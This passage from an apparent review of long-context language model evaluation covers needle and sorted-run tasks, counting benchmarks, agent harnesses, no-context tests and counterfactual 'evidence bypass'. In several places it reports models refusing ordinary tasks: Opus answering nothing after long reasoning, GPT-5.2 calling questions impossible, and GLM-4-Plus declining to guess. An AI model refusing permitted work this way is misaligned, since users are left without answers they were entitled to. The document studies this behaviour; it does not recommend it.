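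| Text | Near-matches | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | None planted | 97% | 62% | 43% |
| Random strings | Eight, scattered | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Random strings | Eight, clustered | 98% | 70% | 64% |
| Real documents | None planted | 61% | 36% | 6% |
| Real documents | Eight, scattered | 49% | 36% | 11% |
| Real documents | Eight, clustered | 93% | 68% | 56% |

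Jain and Velingker suggest that a cluster of near-matches forms a distinctive region, which the model can find quickly and then examine closely for the answer. This would explain why most scores were higher with clustered near-matches than on the plain task.

Opus's drop from 97% to 1% when eight scattered near-matches are planted is harder to explain, because a random list already contains many of them. In each planted near-match of seven strings, the largest comes first, the smallest comes last, and the five between them would be sorted if two of them changed places. Seven random strings can come in 7! = 5,040 orders, and 10 of these fit this pattern. A list of 26,000 strings should therefore contain about 26,000 × 10/5,040, or 52, near-matches by chance. Eight more is a small addition, so the size of the effect needs confirmation from another experiment.

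Opus's accuracy on the random strings fell from 97% to 23% when the task changed from finding a sorted run of five to finding the longest sorted run. To find the longest run, a model has to remember the best one so far as it works through the list.

The number of tokens doesn't determine the difficulty on its own. The researchers made new lists of 60,000 shorter strings that took up the same 128,000 tokens as the original 26,000. GPT-5.4, this time with up to 128,000 tokens of output, solved 92% of the original lists and 10% of the new ones, which had more than twice as many pairs to compare.

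In many failures, the model gave no answer, most often because it ran out of output tokens. Raising GPT-5.4's limit from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens increased its accuracy on the plain task from 62% to 92%. A higher limit did not always help, though. When Jain and Velingker gave Opus 64,000 tokens for five lists on which it had reached the lower limit, it ran out again on some, and on others it wrote 50,000 to 60,000 tokens and then refused to answer.

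Refusals also explain why Opus appeared to do better on another task when it was asked for all matching runs instead of any one. When it was asked for any one, which is easier, all its failures were refusals.

In their written reasoning before the limit, some open models reached the right part of the list, then expressed doubt and repeated the same line over and over. Others copied out long sections of the list. A model that reaches the correct run but never gives an answer has found the evidence and has not drawn a wrong conclusion from it.

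### When every passage is evidence

A task can also require the model to use the whole text. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) takes short texts that people have already sorted into categories, such as text messages labelled as spam or genuine, and removes the labels. Some questions ask how many of the messages are spam, so the model must classify every message and add up the results. Others cover only certain users or dates, or ask whether spam became more common after a given day.

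Each message is easy to classify, and Bertsch and colleagues removed those that two weaker models both got wrong. The difficulty comes from the number of messages. A message with its date and user number averages about 57 tokens, so a 128,000-token context holds roughly 2,200 of them.

Suppose 415 messages are spam and a model answers 412. It may have skipped three spam messages, judged three to be genuine, or lost count. Skipping is an evidence error and the other two are reasoning errors, but all three give the same answer. Mistakes may also cancel out. A model that overlooks ten spam messages and counts ten genuine ones as spam gives the right number.

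Under a strict definition, where missing even one message counts as an evidence error, nearly every attempt would contain one. A model with a 99.9% chance of taking each message into account would include all 2,200 in only about 11% of attempts (0.999²²⁰⁰). The benchmark's scoring is more lenient and gives an answer that is off by d a score of 0.75ᵈ, so an error of three earns 0.42 points out of 1.

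An oracle test cannot help with these questions, because the evidence is the full text and both runs would be identical. Bertsch and colleagues instead put the correct label next to each message, so the model no longer has to classify messages, only select and count them. This raised the scores of four models by 0.8 to 10.9 points, so misjudged messages cannot explain most of the failures. The gains were not consistently larger for longer texts, as they would be if the main problem were a growing number of classification mistakes.

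GPT-5 scored 85.6 out of 100 at 8,000 tokens and 46.4 at 128,000. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 90.9 to 62.4. But a low average can hide very different behaviour:

- DeepSeek-R1 scored below the level of random guessing, and in a sample of 2,400 of its responses, 56% contained no answer. It tended to label every message in turn until it ran out of tokens.
- GPT-5.2 often called the task impossible. At 256,000 tokens it attempted 32% of the questions and got 53% of those right, or 17% of all questions. GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% of those right, or 37% of all questions.

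GPT-5.2 answered a larger share of its attempted questions correctly than GPT-5 did, so it may be better at finding and using evidence. Counting refusals as failures to find or use evidence would make it look worse. But GPT-5 may have attempted harder questions, so the two rates are not strictly comparable.

Bertsch and colleagues also built a version from transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which people play Dungeons & Dragons. It asks for totals such as the number of dice rolls in an episode, and the answers come from statistics that fans compiled by hand. GPT-5 scored 16 to 18 points lower when it worked with a search tool for up to five steps than when it read the transcripts directly, even though much of the talk is irrelevant to any one question. A search for "roll" can turn up many rolls without showing whether any are missing, and players may discuss the same roll several times.

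### When each finding decides the next search

Some tasks alternate between finding and reasoning. To follow a chain of assignments, for example, a model must understand the first link before it can search for the second. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B retrieved a fact from a fixed position in all 30 trials at each length up to about 28,000 tokens, but its accuracy at following a chain of six assignments fell to about 30% by 16,000 tokens.

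Pham and colleagues built LongHarness Bench (September 2026) around tasks in which what the model finds affects where it should look next. The four tasks are:

- **People:** The text contains about 120,000 tokens of documents about 160 people. The model must find the five who meet all of three to five conditions. A fondness for watermelon counts as enjoying fruit, but a watermelon-scented candle does not.
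- **Memos:** The text has 700 memos with 2,500 statements, and 15 memos contain a claim that conflicts with other memos. For example, one memo puts the teacher of Algebra 101 in a Friday slot. The conflict appears only when the model combines a memo naming Ms. Lee as the teacher with another that puts her in a Monday slot.
- **Tracing:** The text has 320 records of small computations, each with a function, an input and an output. The model must follow an eight-step program by finding the right record for each step, and the result of one step can be the input of a later one.
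- **Pairs:** The text has 200 Python programs, and the model must find the five pairs that do the same thing. Many other programs look similar but behave differently.

In the people task, deciding what to look for first is already part of the reasoning, because the order affects how much work is needed. At least one of the four conditions applies to no more than 16 of the 160 people, but the model is not told which. Checking all four conditions for everyone takes 640 checks. A model that started with the rarest condition would need 160 checks for that condition and at most 48 for the other three.

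Pham and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol both reading the text directly and working in four harnesses. OpenCode and mini-swe-agent work with files and commands, RLM, from *Recursive Language Models*, uses further model calls, and ReAct provides a search tool that finds passages similar in meaning to a query. Only completely correct answers counted.

| | People | Memos | Tracing | Pairs | Average | Cost per item |
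|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reading | 58% | 44% | 94% | 44% | 60.0% | $0.82 |
| mini-swe-agent | 42% | 100% | 88% | 42% | 68.0% | $0.82 |
| RLM | 44% | 92% | 76% | 2% | 53.5% | $4.30 |
| ReAct | 32% | 6% | 82% | 52% | 43.0% | $1.93 |
| OpenCode | 56% | 10% | 96% | 0% | 40.5% | $2.90 |

mini-swe-agent had the best average, but its whole advantage came from the memos. There, the model collected the facts in a table and wrote a script to combine them and check every claim. OpenCode had similar tools, but the model often reread the memos or used separate model calls to check overlapping groups of them. ReAct's search returned related memos without completing the chain of facts that exposes a contradiction.

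The same search tool helped with the pairs. Given one program, it found others that appeared to have the same purpose, so the model could compare a short list instead of all 200. RLM also grouped the programs by purpose, but it left too many candidates in each group, and its score fell to 2%.

All the scores are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 items per task and a margin of error of up to ±14 points. The gain on the memos is far too large to be chance, but the differences of a few points on the tracing task could easily be. Weaker models gained more from harnesses. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, rose from 0% with direct reading to an average of 38.5% in OpenCode.

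### One wrong match

In the tracing task, one mistake can send the rest of the search in the wrong direction. Suppose step 1 should produce 12, but the model misjudges a function and gets 11. For step 2, it looks for a record with the input 11. The benchmark includes records for inputs that would result from a wrong choice, so the model may find one and see no sign that anything is wrong. By step 8, it may have collected seven irrelevant records and reasoned correctly about each.

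A labeller who records the first failure would report one reasoning error. Another who compares the model's eight records with the answer key would find that most are missing and report an evidence error. Both rules are reasonable, and other studies disagree over labelling rules partly for this reason. The label "evidence error" would be especially misleading for a developer, since better search would only find the wrong records faster.

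The benchmark also contains wrong matches that can still lead a model to the right final result. For each step, 19 records show the same input and output as the correct one, but their functions would behave differently on other inputs. A model that chooses one of these fails because its answer must also list the correct records.

Small error rates add up over eight steps. A model that handled each step correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only 43% of the traces (0.9⁸). GPT-5.6 Sol completed 94% with direct reading, which corresponds to more than 99% accuracy per step under the same assumption.

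### Searching a text instead of reading it

A model that reads directly receives the whole text, so it uses the context if its answer depends on the right passages. A model in a harness receives only what its commands return. If it never opened the right file, or the harness cut the output short, the failure resembles one of external retrieval. The model fails to use text it received only if it misses a relevant line in that output.

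When mini-swe-agent's script compares facts from the memos, the model doesn't need to have the conflicting memos in its context at the same time. The system as a whole has used the text, but its score doesn't measure whether the model could have found the contradictions by reading.

*ContextBench* (2026) measures a coding agent's search separately from its result. It compares the code the agent retrieved with the code needed to fix a problem, and reports recall and precision for whole files, blocks of code and single lines. The level affects whether an agent appears to have found the evidence or only the code around it. If an agent opens the right 1,000-line file but needs only 10 of those lines, its precision is 100% for files and 1% for lines.

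Choosing search queries also takes some reasoning. *LongR* (2026) found that, on LongBench v2, a model trained to consult the text while reasoning was more accurate overall than external retrieval systems that searched once or repeatedly. According to the paper, repeated searches still depend on good queries, and a failed search can affect the reasoning that follows. The paper also notes that passages resembling the question may lack the surrounding text needed to connect them. A reasoning error could therefore lead to a bad query, which could then cause an evidence error.

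One advantage of harnesses for error analysis is that they can log every command and its output. If the right file never appears in the log, the model did not read it during the task. Direct reading leaves no comparable record of which passages the model overlooked.

### Where the two categories still work

Finding and reasoning can be defended as separate categories even if they aren't separate steps inside the model. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* defines a retrieval loss as the difference between two scores when only the supplied information changes, whether the model searched first, reasoned first or alternated between the two.

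This works only if the tester can give the model the evidence without also giving it the solution. The tasks in this section differ in whether they allow this.

| Task | What the tester would hand over | What the oracle test would show |
|---|---|---|
| Yuki and Dresden | The sentence about the opera house | Whether the model can make the connection once the search is over |
| Sorted run of five strings | The run | Nothing, because the run is the answer |
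| Counting spam | Every message | Nothing, because the text is unchanged |
| Eight-step trace | The eight correct records | Little about choosing records, because their IDs are part of the answer |

Separating finding from reasoning is most useful when the evidence is short, marked in advance, and possible for a reader to find without solving the problem. Banerjee and colleagues' adaptation of NoLiMa meets the first two conditions. Each needle contains a character's name and one fact, and the model has to cite the needle as well as answer, so different labellers would agree on whether the model found it. However, the model may still miss a needle because it missed an inference. The versions with two needles reduce that problem, because the second needle states the connecting fact that the model would otherwise have to know.

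The order of the steps matters less if the model shows each lookup. *RecaLLM* found that models retrieve less accurately after reasoning, and introduced a method for alternating between retrieval and reasoning. When the model marks a passage as recalled, it can write only text that occurs word for word in the context. A labeller can then check each recalled passage and see whether a mistake came before or after it. The marked passages do not show why the model recalled them, so it may still be hard to classify an error when the model recalls the wrong passage.

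In some LongBench v2 questions, finding the evidence can be separated from reasoning about it, and in others it can't. If a question depends on two clauses in a contract, two people could probably mark the same passages before knowing the answer. In a detective novel, a remark about a train timetable may look like background until the reader suspects the person who made it. Before labelling errors on the benchmark, a labeller could have two people mark the evidence for each question without seeing the answer key. The distinction between finding errors and reasoning errors is likely to be meaningful where they choose the same passages, and the labeller could record the other questions as ones where finding and reasoning can't be separated.

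## Does a correct answer show that the model used its context?

A model may give the right answer without using the evidence, because it guessed, remembered the fact from training or relied on the wrong passage. Accuracy scores count such answers as successes, and error analyses miss them because they look only at wrong answers. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly answers "3 channels" but cites a YouTube channel that is irrelevant to the question. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) describes two similar cases. One model, given no text, correctly named the founder of the company that distributed the film *UHF*. Another correctly gave Hancock County as the county of Mark Dismore's birthplace but couldn't name the birthplace itself. It had apparently taken the county from a paragraph about a town in Indiana.

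### Answering without the text

In a no-context test, the model gets the question and the options but not the text. Bai and colleagues ran this test on five models for LongBench v2. The table shows the results for two of them.

| Category | GPT-4o with text | GPT-4o without | GLM-4-Plus with text | GLM-4-Plus without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single documents | 48.6% | 40.0% | 41.7% | 33.7% |
| Multiple documents | 44.0% | 25.6% | 42.4% | 27.2% |
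| Long in-context learning | 58.0% | 32.1% | 46.9% | 25.9% |
| Dialogue histories | 46.2% | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.3% |
| Code repositories | 56.0% | 34.0% | 46.0% | 38.0% |
| Structured data | 51.5% | 18.2% | 48.5% | 6.1% |
| All questions | 50.1% | 33.1% | 44.3% | 27.6% |

Four of the five models scored between 25.8% and 30.0% without the text, which Bai and colleagues consider comparable to random guessing. GPT-4o did better. Its result on single documents is the most striking, because it answered only about 15 more of the 175 questions correctly with the text than without it. After the correction for guessing, its score in this category was about 20% without the text and 31% with it.

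Bai and colleagues suggest that the models had seen some of the documents, novels and code repositories during training. The wording of the options may also have helped the models answer, as it could in the question about the image-generation repository. The no-context test can't separate these two explanations. Testers could partly separate them by also removing the question and leaving only the four options.

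The test shows that memory and clues in the answer options don't explain most of GPT-4o's advantage over guessing. GPT-4o answered about 252 questions correctly with the text and 166 without it, so it answered at least 86 correctly only when it had the text. Some of those 86 may have been lucky guesses. The test doesn't show whether the model used the text for its other correct answers, since a model that knows a novel's plot may still draw on the relevant chapter when it has the book.

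A no-context test can also underestimate how much a model has memorized. A question about "the narrator's brother" may not identify the novel, but the first page will, and the model can then recall the rest of the plot. Some models may also refuse to choose an option when they have no text. GLM-4-Plus answered only 2 of the 33 questions on structured data correctly, while random guessing would average about 8. Guessing on every question would produce a score that low only about 0.5% of the time, so the model probably declined to answer some.

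Despite these limits, the no-context score is essential for interpreting the ordinary score. Xia gives the example of two systems that both score 0.60 with the text. If one scores 0.10 without the text and the other scores 0.50, the text contributed far more to the first system's result.

All five models in Bai and colleagues' test date from 2024, and nobody appears to have published the same test for newer models. The results could well be higher now, because LongBench v2 has been public since December 2024 and later models may have been trained on its questions and answers as well as its documents.

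Recent no-context tests on other benchmarks have given mixed results. For *MGAL*, average accuracy on single-document questions fell from 73% to 31% without the text. Models could still answer questions about well-known facts, such as the 2030 date for international malaria targets, but not about details of a particular document. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) reports that without the passages, models lost 43% of their accuracy on RACE, an older reading test, and about half on QuALITY, whose developers had selected questions to require the passage. Guessing accounts for part of the remaining accuracy, but these scores show that selecting questions this way doesn't make them unanswerable without the text. *SagaScale* (2026), a benchmark of questions on full-length novels, includes a no-context test among its standard results.

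### Checking the quoted evidence

Guan and colleagues checked by hand whether the quotes in correct responses supported the answers. They compared a model trained with EAPO, their method of rewarding good evidence, with a baseline trained on outcomes alone. They drew 100 questions at random from those that both models answered correctly. Three annotators, who did not know which model had written which response, judged whether the quoted evidence was enough on its own to derive the answer. On average, they accepted 97.3% of the EAPO model's responses and 92.6% of the baseline's.

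About 3 of the EAPO model's 100 correct answers and 7 of the baseline's lacked sufficient quoted support. The difference is 4.7 percentage points, with a rough margin of error of ±6 points, so the check is too small to show that EAPO improved the quotes.

The share of correct answers without good evidence is probably higher in general. Questions that both models answered correctly tend to be easy, and they include fewer lucky guesses, because when one model has to guess, the other will often fail. Even the baseline's rate of 7.4% would affect the error analysis on LongBench v2. The baseline answered roughly half of the LongBench v2 questions correctly, so if 7.4% of these answers lacked the evidence, the share of all questions on which it missed evidence would rise from 17.7% to about 21%.

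The annotators were also not asked whether the quotes appeared in the document, so an invented quote could have passed. Even an accurate quote shows only that the text supports the answer, because the model may have recalled the answer from memory and then found a matching sentence.

### Asking the model for its source

A tester could ask the model whether its answer came from the text. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied what determines the reply. They gave four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters a one-sentence document and a factual question, then asked for the source of the answer. When asked for the capital of France after reading "The capital of France is Tokyo", a model would answer "Tokyo" and give the context as its source. If the sentence was about the capital of Canada instead, it would answer "Paris" and cite its own knowledge.

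As a language model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache and uses them to produce later tokens. Afendulev and colleagues edited this cache after the model had answered but before they asked about the source.

They first replaced the stored results for the document with those for a different one. The model could quote the new document, but its stated source never changed. They then took two runs with the same question and answer but different documents, and copied the stored results for the question and answer from one run into the other. The stated source changed in every case to match the run that the results came from. A model with an irrelevant document would now give the context as its source, even though the document and the wording of the conversation had not changed.

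When the models reported where an answer came from, they relied on information left over from producing it, evidently without rereading the document. Their reports were therefore more than explanations made up afterwards. But Afendulev and colleagues could not determine whether this information shows that the model used the document, or only that a suitable document was available. The difference matters when the model's memory and the document agree. If the document says that the capital of France is Paris, a model may give the context as its source even though it would have answered "Paris" anyway.

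The experiment doesn't measure how often models are right about their sources, because the researchers kept only runs in which the answer and the stated source were as expected. Its conversations were also under 300 tokens. In Guan and colleagues' format, the model writes the quotes before the answer, so the quotes may influence the answer, which a statement written afterward cannot do.

Detecting the evidence inside a model is not enough to show that its answer depends on that evidence, either. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, compared a model's internal state on prompts that differed only in the evidence. When they took the internal change produced by the original evidence and added it to a run with altered evidence, the original behaviour returned in 81% of cases on average, so the models had clearly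 processed the evidence. But they also found that a model can represent evidence internally without that evidence reliably determining what it writes.

### Changing the evidence

A counterfactual test checks this dependence more directly by editing the evidence so that it supports a different answer. In the lease example, a tester could change the notice period in the amendment from nine months to twelve, which would move the correct answer from 31 March 2027 to 31 December 2026. If a model gave 31 March 2027 for both versions, its answer did not follow the change in the evidence.

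Xu, Zhao and colleagues call this evidence bypass in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026). They measured it on QASPER, which has 5,049 questions about 1,585 papers on language processing, and on PeerQA, which has 579 questions from peer reviews of 208 papers. For each suitable question, they changed one fact in the paper, such as the name of a method, a number or the direction of an effect, and updated every mention that depended on it. They also made three control versions of each paper by paraphrasing the evidence, deleting it, or adding irrelevant paragraphs from another paper.

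To study how training affects a model's use of evidence, the researchers used on-policy distillation. In this method, a small model writes responses, a larger model gives its own probabilities for each next token, and training moves the small model's probabilities toward the larger model's. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B answered the QASPER questions correctly before and after this training.

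| Version of the paper | Correct response | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original answer | 49.0% | 52.4% |
| Evidence paraphrased | Original answer | 48.7% | 51.9% |
| Evidence edited | New answer | 44.5% | 39.2% |
| Evidence deleted | A statement that the evidence is insufficient | 22.0% | 14.4% |

The training raised the model's ordinary accuracy, but the model became worse at answering from the edited papers and at recognising that evidence was missing. In the controls, its accuracy rose almost as much on the paraphrased papers, and most of the gain remained on the papers with irrelevant insertions, so the model had not simply become sensitive to any change in the text.

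Xu and colleagues measure bypass only on questions that the model answered correctly with the original paper. It rose from 20.1% to 35.8%. Multiplying these rates by accuracy gives shares of all questions:

- Before training, the model answered 49.0% of the questions correctly. It kept the same answer after the edit on 49.0% × 0.201, or about 10% of all questions, and changed it on about 39%.
- After training, it answered 52.4% correctly. It kept the same answer on 52.4% × 0.358, or about 19% of all questions, and changed it on about 34%.

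The share of answers that were both correct and responsive to the edit therefore fell by about 5 points, while accuracy rose by 3.4 points. The entire gain in accuracy came from correct answers that stayed the same when the evidence changed. An answer counts as responsive if the model abandoned it after the edit, even if the model then gave a wrong answer or refused to answer.

The model's citations also became less reliable. The researchers split its responses into single claims and checked each against the passages it cited. The share of relevant claims with proper support fell from 69.8% to 57.0%. Accuracy rose, so a reader who saw only that score would have assumed that the citations had improved too.

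The training's effect on accuracy was 8.7 points worse for the edited papers than for the originals (95% interval: 5.1 to 12.4 points), so this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. On PeerQA, accuracy rose by 2.1 points on the originals and fell by 2.6 points on the edited papers.

### Answers the model already preferred

If bypass comes from memory or expectation, it should be more common when the model favours the original answer before it is given the paper. Xu and colleagues measured this preference in the untrained model, without the paper, and used it to sort the questions into four equal groups. The table shows the bypass rate in each group. The last row gives the rates for a modified form of training that they designed as a remedy.

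| | Weakest preference | Second group | Third group | Strongest preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12% | 16% | 21% | 29% |
| After standard training | 17% | 24% | 34% | 49% |
| After training on paired documents | 14% | 19% | 25% | 35% |

Standard training increased bypass by 5 points where the preference was weakest and by 20 points where it was strongest. In the strongest group, the trained model kept almost half of its correct answers after the paper no longer supported them. A model can have this preference without remembering the particular paper. Papers on language processing often use the same datasets and measures, so a model can give a likely answer to many questions about a paper it has never seen. Xu and colleagues present the link between preference and bypass as an association and do not claim to have identified the mechanism.

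Ordinary training can reward a model that ignores its context. If every question appears with only one document, a model that has learned to respond to the question alone can give exactly the same answers as one that reads the document, and both get the same reward. The same problem affects testing. LongBench v2 pairs each question with one text, so a model's accuracy cannot show whether it read the text.

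Pairing each question with two documents that support different answers helps distinguish models that use the documents from models that ignore them, because a model that ignores them can get at most one of the two right. To discourage models from ignoring the documents, Xu and colleagues train the model on such pairs and penalize it unless, for each document, it rates the supported answer higher than the other document's answer by a set margin.

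With this method, Qwen3-4B scored 51.9% on the original QASPER papers, only half a percentage point less than after standard training. Bypass fell to 25.9%, compared with 20.1% before any training. About 38% of all questions got answers that were both correct and responsive to the edit, by the same multiplication as before, which is close to the 39% before training. Across both datasets and two model sizes, the method recovered 54% to 66% of the accuracy on edited papers that was lost in standard training.

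The penalty was a necessary part of the remedy. When the researchers only added the edited papers to the training data, bypass fell to 27.2%, but accuracy on edited papers was 38.5%, slightly lower than after standard training. The model had learned to stop giving the old answer but had not gotten better at finding the new one. Because a low bypass rate is not enough, testers should also report accuracy on the edited texts.

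Training can improve both accuracy and attention to evidence. In another experiment, the researchers gave the larger model the exact passage that determines the answer, while the small model still received the whole paper. The small model's accuracy rose to 60.6% and its bypass rate fell to 14.8%, both better than before training. This method requires someone to mark the evidence for every training question.

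### When a changed answer is still wrong

A model can fail a counterfactual test even though it read the edited passage. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B with six kinds of edit, using 300 pairs of original and edited texts for each kind. The agent responded correctly to 92% of the paraphrases but to an average of 69% of the edits that changed the meaning.

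Edits to the scope of a statement were among the harder ones, with a success rate of 62%. In one case, according to the text, not all six sensors had passed a test. The agent wrongly concluded that some had passed, when all six may have failed. Because the agent responded to the new wording, this was a reasoning error. Xu and colleagues compare the answer with the original answer, which helps separate such errors from bypass.

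### A benchmark of altered facts

Most benchmarks include no edited texts, but Yun and colleagues built CRiT-QA entirely from them. They started with questions from MuSiQue that require two to four linked facts. A language model replaced the answer to each step with an invented name and rewrote the supporting passages to match, but left the question unchanged. For the question about *UHF*, for example, the passages might name a fictional distributor and a fictional founder.

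Yun and colleagues also added distractors that lead to wrong answers of the right type. A question with four steps has four false chains, each of which diverges from the correct chain at a different step. A model that only picks a person's name from the text because the question asks "who" will therefore often choose the wrong person.

The table shows the share of answers that exactly matched the reference.

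| Text supplied | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 59.1% | 35.0% |
| Altered passages | 50.9% | 24.8% |
| Altered passages and false trails | 47.7% | 19.3% |
| No text | 0% | 0% |

The paper's main results give Gemini 2.5 Pro a lower score, 44.3%, with altered passages and false trails.

The zeros in the last row are expected, because a model can't remember an invented name. So a correct answer on CRiT-QA is much better evidence that the model used the text than one on the original questions. The altered facts alone lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8 points and Qwen2.5-7B's by 10. Yun and colleagues had told the models to answer only from the text, and they attribute these losses to the models' difficulty in overriding remembered facts.

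The losses could have other causes. Some answers to the original questions may have come from memory, which would inflate the scores in the first row. The run without text doesn't show how many did, because it counted only the invented answers as correct. The rewritten passages may also be harder to follow than the originals. Yun and colleagues acknowledge the opposite risk, that the language model's style might reveal which passages matter.

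### When keeping the old answer is reasonable

Counterfactual tests depend on the quality of the edits. If an editor changes a number in one paragraph but leaves the old one in a table, the text gives some support to both answers, and the original may be the better answer. Xu and colleagues used software to look for remaining support for the old answer, and people reviewed the test pairs before any model was tested on them.

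Editing a text to change the correct answer is feasible for a fact in a research paper but much harder for some LongBench v2 texts. In a detective novel, remarks in many chapters may point to the killer. If only the confession were changed, the original suspect would still be the more convincing answer, and a careful reader might well choose that suspect.

A model may also be right to distrust what it reads. A person who read "The capital of France is Tokyo" would assume a mistake, and a useful assistant should probably point it out. Xu and colleagues told the models to use only the supplied document, so a model that kept the old answer at least violated its instructions. They still warn against using how closely a model follows edited documents as a universal measure of trustworthiness, because documents can be false or deliberately misleading.

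Relying too much on documents also causes practical problems. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a language model's technical report, says that training on synthetic long-context questions that all depended on documents made the model rely too heavily on the text it received. Its developers see this as a risk in search, where many retrieved documents are irrelevant. They tested for it by pairing factual questions with documents that did not contain the answer, which ideally should not lower accuracy. A full assessment would combine this test, which penalises following irrelevant text, with a counterfactual test, which penalises ignoring relevant text.

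It is also uncertain how far the bypass rates apply to long-context benchmarks. Xu and colleagues' models had 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and read at most 32,768 tokens, less than half the length of the median LongBench v2 text. Yun and colleagues tested larger models, but on only a few passages. Larger models remember more, which could increase bypass, but they may also follow instructions better, which could reduce it. A model is also more likely to miss the edited passage in a longer text, and may then give the answer its training makes likely.

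For at least some LongBench v2 questions, researchers could test directly whether a model used its context. They could edit the evidence in a contract or financial report so that one of the three wrong options becomes correct, and leave the question and options unchanged. A model that answered both versions correctly would be very unlikely to have relied only on memory or the wording of the options. Blind guessing would get both right one time in 16 on average.
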